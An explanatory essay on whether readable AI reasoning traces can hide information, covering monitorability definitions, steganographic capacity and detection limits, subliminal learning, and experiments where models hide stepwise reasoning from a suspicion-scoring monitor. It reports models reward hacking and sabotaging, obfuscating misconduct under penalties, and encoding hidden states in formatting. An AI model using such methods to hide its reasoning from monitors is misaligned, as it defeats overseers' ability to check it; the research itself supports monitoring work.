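# Can Readable AI Reasoning Hide Information, and What Can Reading Samples of It Show?

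## What is a reasoning trace, and what does it mean to call one legible?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes before its final answer. If a user asks how many days lie between two dates, the model may write out the days in each month, add them up, and correct a mistake before giving the number. Early models did this when a user told them to think step by step. Developers now train models to do it unprompted because it improves their answers to hard questions.

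Developers and outside evaluators read these traces to find out whether a model is doing something it should not. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, is the best-known statement of the hope that this will work. It describes models that exploited a flaw in how a task was scored, or tampered with data, and often wrote as much in the trace, with phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) later found that, in almost every setting, reading the trace worked substantially better than watching only the model's actions and answers.

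Reading reasoning traces is now routine, though most of the readers are machines. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. It also reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring work are weakening. Apart from that, a trace can read clearly and still convey something its reader misses, and the people who vouch for a model's reasoning have usually read only some of it.

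### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as one function applied over and over. Call the user's question S₀ and the model M. In each cycle the model takes in the whole text so far and returns one more token, which joins the end of the text:

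Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

The sign ⊕ means "followed by". The cycles repeat until the answer is complete. Only the text passes from one cycle to the next. In practice, the software stores some of the model's internal results to save time, but the model could compute all of them again from the tokens.

Levy and colleagues offer an analogy in which someone stands in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, their memory resets to what it was when they walked in. Between resets, they can read the board and add one word. A sensible person would write down intermediate results. They might also do several sums in their head and write only the final result, or use abbreviations that an onlooker would misread.

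The text matters because a model can do only a limited amount of work in each cycle. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, which pass information upward through a fixed number of layers. As Korbak and colleagues explain, a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back as input. A long enough chain of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the trace at some point, and the trace serves as working memory.

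Korbak and colleagues claim that long serial reasoning needs the trace, and that humans can by default understand what the model writes there. The first claim follows from the architecture, while the second is an observation about current models, which learn from human text and tend to keep using words as humans do. They acknowledge that a model could in principle use its tokens with completely different meanings, and that on easier tasks a model may tend to write a trace even when it doesn't need one.

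### What training does to the wording

Developers can shape a trace's wording directly by fine-tuning a model on questions with worked solutions, adjusting it so that each token of each solution becomes more probable. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, used this method to build models with known defects. They fine-tuned copies of a small open model on 5,000 examples for each of three kinds of puzzle. One copy learned from ordinary solutions, another from solutions in which a fixed codebook had replaced the numerals and key terms, and a third from solutions that belonged to a different puzzle, with the right answer attached. The copies adopted the styles of their training examples, so the style of a trace can be a result of which examples developers chose.

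In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, the training program checks each final answer, and the token sequences that led to right answers become more probable. The reward doesn't depend on the trace's wording, so a right answer gets the same reward whether the trace is in plain English or private shorthand.

A model under no pressure to make its trace look good has no reason to keep bad intentions out of it, and OpenAI gives this as a reason to expect traces to be informative. But the reward also does nothing to keep the trace readable, and Korbak and colleagues point to earlier work in which models trained on outcomes drifted away from legible English.

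The freedom is also incomplete. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that already writes like its human sources. A length penalty pushes the model to skip steps. The same network usually writes both the trace and the answer, so training answers to please people can also change the traces. How much these effects matter at scale is unsettled. OpenAI's 2025 study looked at two of its large training runs and found no meaningful loss of monitorability, but OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over what its trace contains.

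### Legible, complete, faithful, monitorable

People who call a trace "clear" or "transparent" may mean any of four properties. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines two of them, legibility and coverage. A trace is *legible* if a given reader can follow its language and reasoning, even where the reasoning is confused or wrong. Its *coverage* is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer it contains. A trace is *faithful* if it matches the process the model actually used to reach its answer. *Monitorability* is broader. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which people can use a system's actions, outputs and any other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

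An invented example shows how these can differ. A shop packs pens in boxes of 12. Ana buys seven boxes and gives away 15 pens. How many pens does she have left? The model correctly answers 69. Before answering, it might have written any of the following.

| Trace | Legible to an English reader | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Seven boxes of 12 make 84 pens. 84 minus 15 is 69. | Yes | Full |
| I need the number she bought, less the number she gave away. That comes to 69. | Yes | Partial: the multiplication is missing |
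| Siedem razy dwanaście to osiemdziesiąt cztery. Minus piętnaście to sześćdziesiąt dziewięć. | No | Full, once someone translates the Polish |

The table has no column for faithfulness because a trace's wording doesn't show whether it is faithful. Suppose the model had found an answer key, copied 69 from it, and then written the trace in the top row. That trace would be perfectly legible and have full coverage, but it would be unfaithful. If another run produced the same words by multiplying and subtracting, its trace would be faithful. A faithful trace for the run that copied would be "The key gives 69, so I will answer 69." Emmons and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning. They therefore measure legibility and coverage instead.

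Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the model used the key. The evaluator can't tell from the tidy calculation, but can tell from a log showing that the model opened the file. A system can therefore be monitorable in the same respect in which its trace is unfaithful. The reverse can also happen, when a trace openly describes misconduct but an inattentive monitor fails to flag it.

OpenAI's 2025 study stresses that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, and a more capable monitor can get more out of the same text. Legibility also depends on the reader, so calling a trace legible is incomplete without saying who can read it. The Polish trace, for example, is clear to a Polish reader. Emmons and colleagues use the person who wrote the prompt as the standard reader, which is reasonable, though other choices are possible.

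### How a legible trace can mislead

The simplest deception to describe is steganography, the hiding of a message in ordinary-looking material. The sentences mean what they appear to mean, and the model's phrasing carries a second message. In the pen problem, "84 minus 15" and "84 take away 15" mean the same thing to an ordinary reader, but a decoder who knows that "minus" stands for yes and "take away" for no receives one extra bit. Punctuation, spacing and capital letters could also carry hidden information.

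A trace can also mislead because its words no longer mean what they seem to. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a series that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, where each number depends on all the earlier ones. Imagine a program that adds 10 to each number when writing it down and subtracts 10 when reading it back. Its working would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and its final answer, after one last subtraction, would be correct. Someone who took the written numbers at face value would misread all of them. This differs from the pen example, where the apparent meaning was true but the text also carried a second one. Levy and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might also be a code for something else. Their program is a thought experiment, so it shows that such traces are possible but not how common they are. Models learn ordinary human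 usage from their training text, which is a reason to think such traces are not the norm.

Finally, the trace may leave out the work that determined the answer, as when the model copied the answer key. Levy and colleagues describe a milder version, a program that computes two Catalan numbers per cycle and writes down only one. No decoder can help when the work is missing from the trace. "Hidden information" here means what a trace conveys to the model or another decoder but not to its reader. The term covers concealed messages and words whose meanings have shifted, but it does not strictly cover reasoning that left no mark on the text.

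*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) similarly distinguishes traces that lack the relevant information from traces that contain it in a form the reader cannot understand, and treats missing information as the more acute problem. Recent models support this view. OpenAI reports that models are better at reasoning without a trace if they predict text better or have certain changes of architecture. When the company released its Astra model, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that it looked able to "solve hard competition math problems entirely in its head" (quoted in TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). The argument from working memory still holds for tasks that are hard enough, but there are fewer such tasks as models do more per cycle. Korbak and colleagues warned of this in 2025.

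### From one readable trace to a verdict on the model

Four claims tend to run together in discussions of readable reasoning, and each needs something that the one before it did not.

*This trace is readable.* A reader can check this by reading it. The only thing left to specify is who the reader is.

Calling a set of traces readable also assumes that somebody read all of them and judged them by the same standard. That is easy to accept for ten short traces, but harder for several thousand long ones divided among different people or given to an AI grader, because we then also have to assume that the readers would agree.

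The claim that a model's reasoning is readable in general mostly covers traces that nobody has read. It assumes that the traces people did read resemble the others, which depends on how they were chosen, and that people read enough of them to find a rare unreadable kind. It also assumes a definite population of traces, from a particular version of the model on particular kinds of task. For example, Emmons and colleagues used an AI grader and found average legibility above 99% for four of the five models they tested and about 97% for the other. They graded only traces that led to correct answers on hard benchmark questions. They excluded wrong answers on the grounds that a model facing a question too hard for it writes confused traces for reasons unrelated to transparency. That is a sensible way to study whether successful reasoning is legible, but it makes the figures a poor guide to how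 the same models write when they fail or when they work for hours on somebody's code. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may overestimate how monitorable a model is in practice.

Legible reasoning can still hide information. Someone could read every trace a model had ever written, find each one perfectly legible, and still not know whether the phrasing carried a second message, whether the model used words in the sense the reader understood, or whether the text included the step that decided the answer. The claim that readable reasoning hides nothing assumes that none of these failures occurred, and that assumption needs evidence other than the clarity of the prose.

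Reading traces is still useful because a trace that openly describes sabotage is good evidence of trouble, even if other traces conceal things. A clean trace is much weaker evidence that a model is harmless, and Korbak and colleagues warn that it can create a "false sense of safety" where the model could have done the harmful reasoning internally. For the same reason, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) would have developers also test which dangerous things a model can do without writing a trace before they base a formal argument for its safety on its traces.

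## How much can ordinary-looking text carry without the reader noticing?

The open scientific study of steganography began in 1983, when the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but the warden, Willy, reads every letter between them. If he sees anything in cipher, he puts them both in solitary confinement, so Alice has to hide her message in a letter that looks ordinary to him. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* explains that Simmons had a practical case in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report how many missiles were there but not where they were. Each side had to work out how the other's equipment might secretly transmit more than the treaty allowed.

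By convention, Willy knows Alice's full method and lacks only the key, a secret she shares with Bob, who needs it to read the message. A person or AI monitor reading a reasoning trace is in Willy's position.

### Capacity comes from free choices

In the pen problem, the choice between "minus" and "take away" could carry one bit. Twenty such choices, each between two equally natural wordings, can carry 20 bits, because they combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. If Alice and Bob had agreed on a numbered list of about a million items, those 20 choices could identify any item on it, and nothing in the letter would have to be false or odd.

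*Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, a forum post about AI models, calls this freedom of wording, including sentence structure, word order and spelling, the "null space" of natural language. Wartime censors knew that a telegram's wording could carry a hidden message. Anderson recounts that one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?"

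Text can carry less hidden information when the alternative wordings aren't equally natural. If ordinary writers use one phrase 90% of the time and its synonym 10% of the time, Alice has to keep roughly to those proportions, and each choice then carries only about 0.47 bits on average. Her subject also limits her, since a letter about the weather has to stay on that topic. Even so, a 5,000-word trace with one choice between two equally natural wordings in every 50 words could carry 100 bits, or about 21 letters of the alphabet. That is plenty for the answer to a multiple-choice question, though very little for an escape plan.

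### What it takes to notice

Capacity doesn't settle whether Willy would become suspicious. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats his task as a statistical test between two explanations of the same text. Either Alice wrote an ordinary letter, or she wrote one with a message in it. Let P(x) be the probability that ordinary writing produces the text x, and Q(x) the probability that message-bearing writing produces it. Cachin calls a scheme ε-secure if the relative entropy between the two is at most ε:

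D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x) / Q(x)] ≤ ε

For each text, the logarithm measures how much more likely the text is under ordinary writing than under message-bearing writing. The sum averages this over ordinary texts, and is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Cachin uses base-2 logarithms, which give the result in bits, but the natural logarithms used here give it in nats and simplify the next steps.

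Suppose each trace contains one choice between two phrases. An ordinary writer uses each phrase half the time, while a writer with something to hide uses the first one 51% of the time. The relative entropy is almost exactly 0.0002 nats.

Now suppose that a reader has n independent traces, and either all of them are ordinary or all of them carry messages. Relative entropy adds up over independent samples, so for the whole set it is at most nε. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on the total variation, TV, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two kinds of writing give to any event:

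TV ≤ √(nε / 2)

*Lecture Notes 27*, from a Carnegie Mellon University statistics course, proves the last step. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same chain of results to bound how much a given number of human comparisons can reveal.

With ε = 0.0002 and n = 100, nε/2 is 0.01, and its square root is 0.1. Even the best possible detector is therefore right at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random. In the example of the two phrases, counting phrases in 100 traces would give the right verdict about 54% of the time, which is close to this limit.

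More traces help if ε is above zero. For large samples, *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) gives a tighter limit on the total variation, √(1 − e^(−nε)), which the last row of the table below uses.

| Traces read, with ε = 0.0002 | Best possible detector is right at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 96.5% |

These figures are ceilings, and a real reader could do much worse. They are also calculated for a model that hides something in every trace. If it did so in only one trace in a hundred, the relative entropy per trace would fall at least a hundredfold, and the ceiling for 100 traces would drop from 55% to 50.5%.

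Willy is even less likely to catch a hidden message if he never accuses an innocent writer. Cachin shows that his chance of missing it is then at least e^(−ε), where ε is in nats. For the 100 traces in the example, this is e^(−0.02), so he would miss it at least 98% of the time.

Summarising the traces first can't add evidence of a hidden message. Cachin uses the standard result that no fixed processing of a text can increase the relative entropy between the two explanations, that the text carries a hidden message and that it doesn't. A legibility score is one such form of processing, so an evaluator who sees only the scores can have no more evidence than the traces contained, and will probably have far less.

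If ε is zero, message-bearing text has exactly the same distribution as ordinary text. The total variation is then zero for any n, so a reader without the key does no better than chance, however many traces they read. Cachin proves that such schemes exist for some kinds of cover text. In the simplest case, ordinary text already consists of random bits, and the sender scrambles the message with an equally random key. But Cachin adds that "no warden would allow the prisoners" to exchange random bits. The guarantee also holds only if the mathematical description of ordinary text is accurate, and English prose is much harder to describe than random bits.

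### When a model writes to itself

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) applies the prisoners' roles to AI models. A sender writes the text, a receiver uses it, and an auditor takes the warden's place. In a single reasoning trace, the sender is the model at an earlier token and the receiver is the same model at a later one.

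The writer and reader of a hidden message don't need to agree on a code in advance. They share the same weights, the numbers set during training, so any habit of writing a phrase under certain conditions can come with a matching habit of reading it. The developer has the weights too, but nobody can yet simply read such a rule out of them, so in practice they could serve as a key that the developer can't use.

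*Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* describes how training might produce a code without any intention to deceive. Suppose a model sees a useful clue at the first step of a task and loses access to it later. The model's choices of wording are random at first, but some happen to correlate with the clue, and traces containing them lead to right answers slightly more often. If developers then train the model on its successful traces, the correlation between wording and clue becomes stronger.

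A commenter on the post asks why the model wouldn't just write the clue down. In most tasks, writing openly is the easier way to pass on information. A hidden channel seems useful only if something discourages open writing, such as a penalty for mentioning the clue, or if a private code is more efficient than plain language. This is a good reason to doubt that hidden codes arise by default, but a weaker one where developers penalise what they see in traces.

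Another dispute in the comments is about a common training penalty that grows as the model's wording departs from the original model's. The penalty is a relative entropy, so it increases with any consistent new preference between synonyms, even one that a human reader would consider meaningless. The post's author agrees, but argues that the penalty is smallest where the original model was already undecided between wordings, and that the extra change would not stand out because legitimate learning changes the wording too. The commenter expects training to change the concepts in a trace more readily than its grammar. Neither offers an experiment, and the author accepts that only experiments could settle the question.

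Cachin's result also applies less well to reasoning traces than to letters, because it assumes the reader knows what ordinary text looks like. Anwar and colleagues point out that collecting a reference set of innocent traces would be circular, since the collector would first have to know which traces were innocent. Normal writing also differs between models and training methods, so a reference set from one model may not suit another. Anwar and colleagues instead propose comparing what different models can do with the same text. The ceilings in the table therefore overstate what a reader without a reference set can detect.

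The reader of traces has an advantage over the warden in another respect, because an evaluator can usually give the model the same question many times. Suppose a model always wrote "minus" when a certain fact was true and "take away" when it was false. Across many different questions, the two phrases might appear equally often. But if the evaluator asked one question 20 times, the model would use the same phrase all 20 times, where an ordinary writer would vary. This simple code would badly fail Cachin's version of the definition for readers who know the circumstances of a message. A code that changed with the surrounding text could escape the check, but it would be harder for a model to learn. Even to catch the simple code, someone would have to think of counting that particular pair of phrases.

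Cachin's proof assumes two parties who already have a scheme and a key, and it shows that a warden may be unable to detect that they are using it. None of these results gives the probability that a training run will produce such a scheme, or that a model would use one if it had it. To estimate those probabilities, researchers need evidence about actual models, including experiments in which models try to compute through hidden text.

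### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can pass on information through unrelated-looking text without anyone designing a code, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on models whose weights are public.

The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and to "imbue" its answers with that love. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on these lists without showing it the instruction. Finally, they ask the student 50 questions about favourite animals and the like, 100 times each.

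A human reader would find nothing about wolves in the lists. Yet in Nief and colleagues' experiment, training raised the share of answers that mentioned a wolf from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with the student's default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The share reached 97.9% when they trained and tested with a different system prompt.

The effect was also fragile. When they trained with the default prompt and tested with no prompt, it shrank to about 13%. Preferences for dolphins did not transfer, and no preference transferred in Llama 3.1, another model they tried. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the teacher's preference came from a prompt, and transfer failed for a more complex bias, the belief that AI is superior to humans. But *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that preferences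 for animals and faces can pass between models that process both images and text, and that the effect grows with the amount of training data.

Nief and colleagues attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model without chat training. Subliminal learning therefore doesn't always require LoRA, but it may in the models that Nief and colleagues studied.

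The teacher and student in the original experiments usually started as copies of the same base model. Cloud and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that, under suitable conditions, a student with the same starting weights as the teacher moves in the teacher's direction when it learns to imitate the teacher's output on any subject. They found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that transfer might require a common origin.

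Tang and colleagues tested this with two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference, and counted the runs in which the student's preference was stronger than every control's.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
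| Pythia, same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is usually much weaker. The medians leave out runs that failed to beat the controls, so they make the weaker conditions look stronger than they were. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models also came after such long training that the student's general language ability had declined.

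To look for the signal in the numbers, Tang and colleagues then counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, and made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists had no meaningful order and no connection to the prompts, but they still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia. In OLMo they produced only 5–36%. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling a teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so the signal in those models seems to depend more on order.

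Subliminal learning can't be perfect steganography in Cachin's sense. If the teacher's lists had exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones, training on them would have the same effect as training on ordinary ones. The lists must therefore differ statistically, and someone with enough of them from the teacher and from its unmodified base model could in principle detect the difference, although a person looking for mentions of animals would not. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result for pairs of better and worse answers chosen so that training on them would instil a trait. The pairs look unrelated to the trait, and they work on students of a different model type, but a program that searches for a prompt to account for the data recovered descriptions of the trait.

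These experiments are only partly comparable to a model reading its own reasoning trace. The student model learns a faint pattern over thousands of examples as its weights change. A model reading its own trace has fixed weights and a single text, and would have to use the hidden information before it finished its answer. Subliminal learning is closer to training a new model on an older model's traces, particularly if both started from the same base model. The new model might pick up a preference that none of the traces mentions, even if a reader had approved every one of them.

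## Can AI models reason inside text that seems to be about something else?

A model that hides a message in ordinary text already has the message. Solving a problem in secret is harder, because the model has to work out each step from the hidden result of the previous one.

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes three abilities. In *steganographic messaging*, a model hides information it already has in innocuous text and doesn't use the text to compute anything. In *encoded reasoning*, it works through a problem in text that readers can't follow, and doesn't disguise that the text is unreadable. In *steganographic reasoning*, it works through a problem step by step inside text that appears to be about something else.

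Suppose a lamp is off, and a model gets 24 instructions, each either to flip the lamp's switch or to leave it alone. If someone gives the model the state after every instruction and the model hides those states in a recipe, that is messaging. If the model works out the states itself and writes "marinade" for on and "vantage" for off, that is encoded reasoning, and anybody can see that something is odd. To reason steganographically, the model would have to hide each state in a sensible recipe and use what it had already written to recover the last state and work out the next.

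Long enough reasoning has to pass through the trace, so developers would like to argue that a model isn't doing a long, dangerous task if the steps aren't there. Steganographic reasoning would defeat this argument, because the steps would be in the trace but look like text about something else. Encoded reasoning doesn't defeat it, since a reader would notice the gibberish. Messaging doesn't either, because the model would first have to work out the message without the text.

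### What earlier experiments had shown

Roger and Greenblatt (*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, 2023) taught GPT-3.5-Turbo to hide one intermediate result. The model had to guess a user's politics and give a political answer the user would like. The only clues were the user's year of birth and whether they had liked the president elected when they were a certain age, so the model first had to work out the election year. Roger and Greenblatt assigned a different opening sentence to each of 18 possible years and fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples that began with the matching sentence. It then agreed with users more often than a model that answered directly. Opening sentences chosen at random gave no such benefit, so the improvement came from the information in the choice of sentence. But the researchers had supplied the code linking sentences to years, it carried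 only one step of reasoning, and the model did not learn to use it accurately in two of the six training runs.

Researchers later asked whether models could learn to hide their reasoning without being trained on examples of hidden reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising a model for describing misconduct in its trace can remove the description without stopping the misconduct. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) found that models penalised for using certain words in their traces can learn to substitute other words while continuing to use the same reasoning.

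Skaf and colleagues call their result steganographic because the monitor in their experiments, a program that searched for forbidden strings, couldn't detect the substitutes. Schulz and colleagues class it as encoded reasoning because the text wasn't disguised as being about something else. They also point out that Baker and colleagues didn't show that the model was still computing through its altered trace. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024), Mathew, Matthews and colleagues showed that messaging can emerge when developers train models against a monitor. If training can produce messaging and encoded reasoning, it might also produce the combination. Schulz and colleagues tested how easily models learn all three.

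### How the experiment worked

Each test of steganographic reasoning gave the model a main task to answer openly and a side task to work through in secret. An encoding scheme specified how to record the side task's intermediate results in the main answer. The researchers switched off the reasoning trace and had the model do both tasks in its answer, so that a failure couldn't be due to poor control over the trace. The model ended with its solution to the side task, on a separate line that the monitor didn't see.

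One side task was the lamp problem, with the states written as 0 and 1. Another was a running total in which the model kept only the remainder after division by three. The third was a shell game, in which a ball starts under one of five cups and each instruction rearranges the cups. A Transformer can compute a running total from many inputs in parallel, without writing down the intermediate results. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, a Transformer can't track the ball this way in shell games of unlimited length, but that doesn't settle whether it can in a game of ten moves.

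For most main tasks, which were real questions from chatbot users or short mathematical problems, the schemes used formatting such as bold type or extra spaces. The exception was a packing problem, in which the model had to try random selections of items for a bag with a weight limit and then report the most valuable selection that fitted. The scheme recorded each state of the lamp by putting item A in the bag or leaving it out.

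| Attempt | Hidden instruction | Lamp | Item A in the bag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Keep | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | Change | 0 | No |
| 4 | Change | 1 | Yes |

A reader sees four arbitrary attempts at packing a bag, which is what the main task asked for.

Schulz and colleagues measured *encoding accuracy*, the share of intermediate values that could be decoded correctly from the answer. They separately measured how often the model got the final answer to the side task right, and compared this with two baselines. In the first, the model answered the side task with no written reasoning, and in the second it could reason freely in plain text. A model has to beat the first baseline to show that the hidden text helped, because otherwise it may have solved the side task internally and only recorded the results.

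Another model, GPT-5-mini, rated each answer from 1 to 10 for anything that seemed not to serve the main task. The researchers counted answers scoring 3 or below as covert. Ordinary answers averaged between 1.0 and 1.5, while answers with irrelevant digits or words added at the start averaged between 8.7 and 9.9. A low score means only that the text looked normal to a reader who didn't know the scheme. A monitor with a description of the formatting schemes could have decoded them directly.

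### Learning from instructions and examples

The simplest way to elicit the behaviour was to describe it in the prompt and give two worked examples. Eight models tried this with ten-step side tasks while answering questions from chatbot users. Several were good at hiding values they had been given. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, did so with 87% accuracy and an average suspicion score of 1.2. When the models had to compute the values themselves, they were either accurate or covert, but almost never both.

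The models usually encoded the first few values correctly and did no better than chance on the rest. Schulz and colleagues infer that the models worked out the first few values internally and then wrote them down, so the encoding only conveyed results they already had. To work out the later values, the models would have had to use the hidden ones as working memory.

On the shell game, no model did better with steganographic reasoning than with no written reasoning. GPT-5.5 did do better with encoded reasoning, and extra examples improved its encoded reasoning further but not its steganographic reasoning. One apparent success came on the lamp problem, where GPT-5.5 hid the states in capital letters and got all 49 of its covert answers right, compared with 45 out of 50 without written reasoning. This is weak evidence, because it was one of many comparisons and the model could nearly solve the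 problem without writing anything.

The packing problem gave a much clearer result. GPT-5.5 correctly encoded the state at all 24 steps, and 92% of its final answers were right. Without written reasoning it scored 46%, about what it would get by guessing. The other eight models that tried the problem failed, so this was not a general ability of frontier models, but one of them could reason steganographically from a prompt alone.

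### Learning from rewards

Schulz and colleagues next used reinforcement learning on a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B. In runs with a monitor, the reward for each answer was

R = 0.1f + a × [1 − (1 − c)(s − 1)/9]

Here f is 1 if the answer has the right format and 0 otherwise, a is the encoding accuracy, and s is the suspicion score. The constant c is the fraction of the accuracy reward that remains at maximum suspicion. It was 0.1 in the runs on mathematical problems, so an accurate answer with the maximum suspicion score lost 90% of that reward.

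With a five-step lamp problem and a scheme given in the prompt, the model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred training steps. Its steganographic reasoning had reached only 69% encoding accuracy after 760 steps. A model that knew the first two states and guessed the other three would average 70%, which could explain this score. The results by position fit that explanation fairly well, since the first state was always right and accuracy was near chance from the third onwards.

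The monitor's penalty for suspicion doesn't explain the failure, because messaging faced the same penalty. An unsuitable scheme doesn't seem to explain it either. When the model designed its own schemes for a ten-step problem, it reached 98% on encoded reasoning within 100 training steps and 99% on messaging within 140. Steganographic reasoning stayed between 54% and 59% from training step 100 until the last test at step 280, compared with 50% for chance.

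When the visible text was about the packing problem, the same model's accuracy at encoding a nine-step lamp problem rose from chance to 100% in about twenty training steps, while its suspicion score fell from 3.3 to 1.2. However, this training rewarded the model for each correct hidden value, which no developer would deliberately do in normal training.

Schulz and colleagues therefore repeated the run with a reward that depended on the lamp's final state, not the hidden values. Qwen3.6-35B learned nothing in 40 steps. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B gave the right final answer every time by step 30, and its encoding accuracy rose to 100% over the same period. The reward did not depend on the encoding, so the model apparently adopted it because it helped it reach the right answer.

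This is the closest the study comes to hidden reasoning arising as a by-product of ordinary rewards, but it's still some way off. The prompt described the encoding scheme, so the model didn't have to invent one. The result also wasn't covert by the study's own standard, because the average suspicion score was 5.2. In the packing runs c was 0.5, so a score of 5.2 reduced the reward for a correct answer by only about 23%. Suspicion had fallen to about 4 when training stopped, and might have fallen further with more training.

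### Learning from worked examples

A model can fail to learn a behaviour through reinforcement learning because it never happens to produce it during training, even if it could. Fine-tuning avoids this by training the model on answers that already contain the correct hidden values. Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned six models on mathematical problems with nine-step side tasks and counted the training steps each model needed to reach 95% encoding accuracy.

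| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not by 21,000 | 1,900 | Not by 19,000 |
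| Inkling | 1,000 | Not by 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

"Reasoning" in the table means steganographic reasoning. The models learned it in six of the eleven cases, and it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Encoded reasoning took no more than 200 steps in any case. We can conclude little from two of the failures, Inkling on the running total and Qwen on the shell game, because those models were trained for only twice as many steps as they had needed for messaging. In the other three failures, the models were trained for about ten times as many steps as they had needed for messaging, or more.

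Qwen's progress on the running total was also very uneven. It didn't get a whole nine-step sequence right until training step 4,300, and it still got fewer than one in ten right at around step 9,500. Its success rate then passed 90% within about 900 more training steps. An evaluator who tested it at step 9,000 would have had good reason to conclude that it couldn't do the task, shortly before it learned to.

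The packing problem was again much easier. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B on it, messaging was perfect after 25 steps, and steganographic reasoning reached 99% after 50.

### Did the models use what they had hidden?

A model could reach high encoding accuracy by solving the side task internally and then recording the results. To check for this, Schulz and colleagues took a model's own text, replaced one hidden value with a wrong one, and had the model continue from there. The later values should follow from the error if the model was reading the hidden values, and should be correct if it was working them out afresh from the instructions.

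In the two successful reinforcement-learning runs on the packing problem, 84% and 71% of the later values followed the error. For the fine-tuned Qwen model, the share depended on the error's position. Only 2.5% of later running totals followed an error in the first hidden value, compared with 45% for an error in the fourth value and between 80% and 95% for errors after that. The model could apparently recompute a total from a few inputs, but for longer sequences it relied on what it had written.

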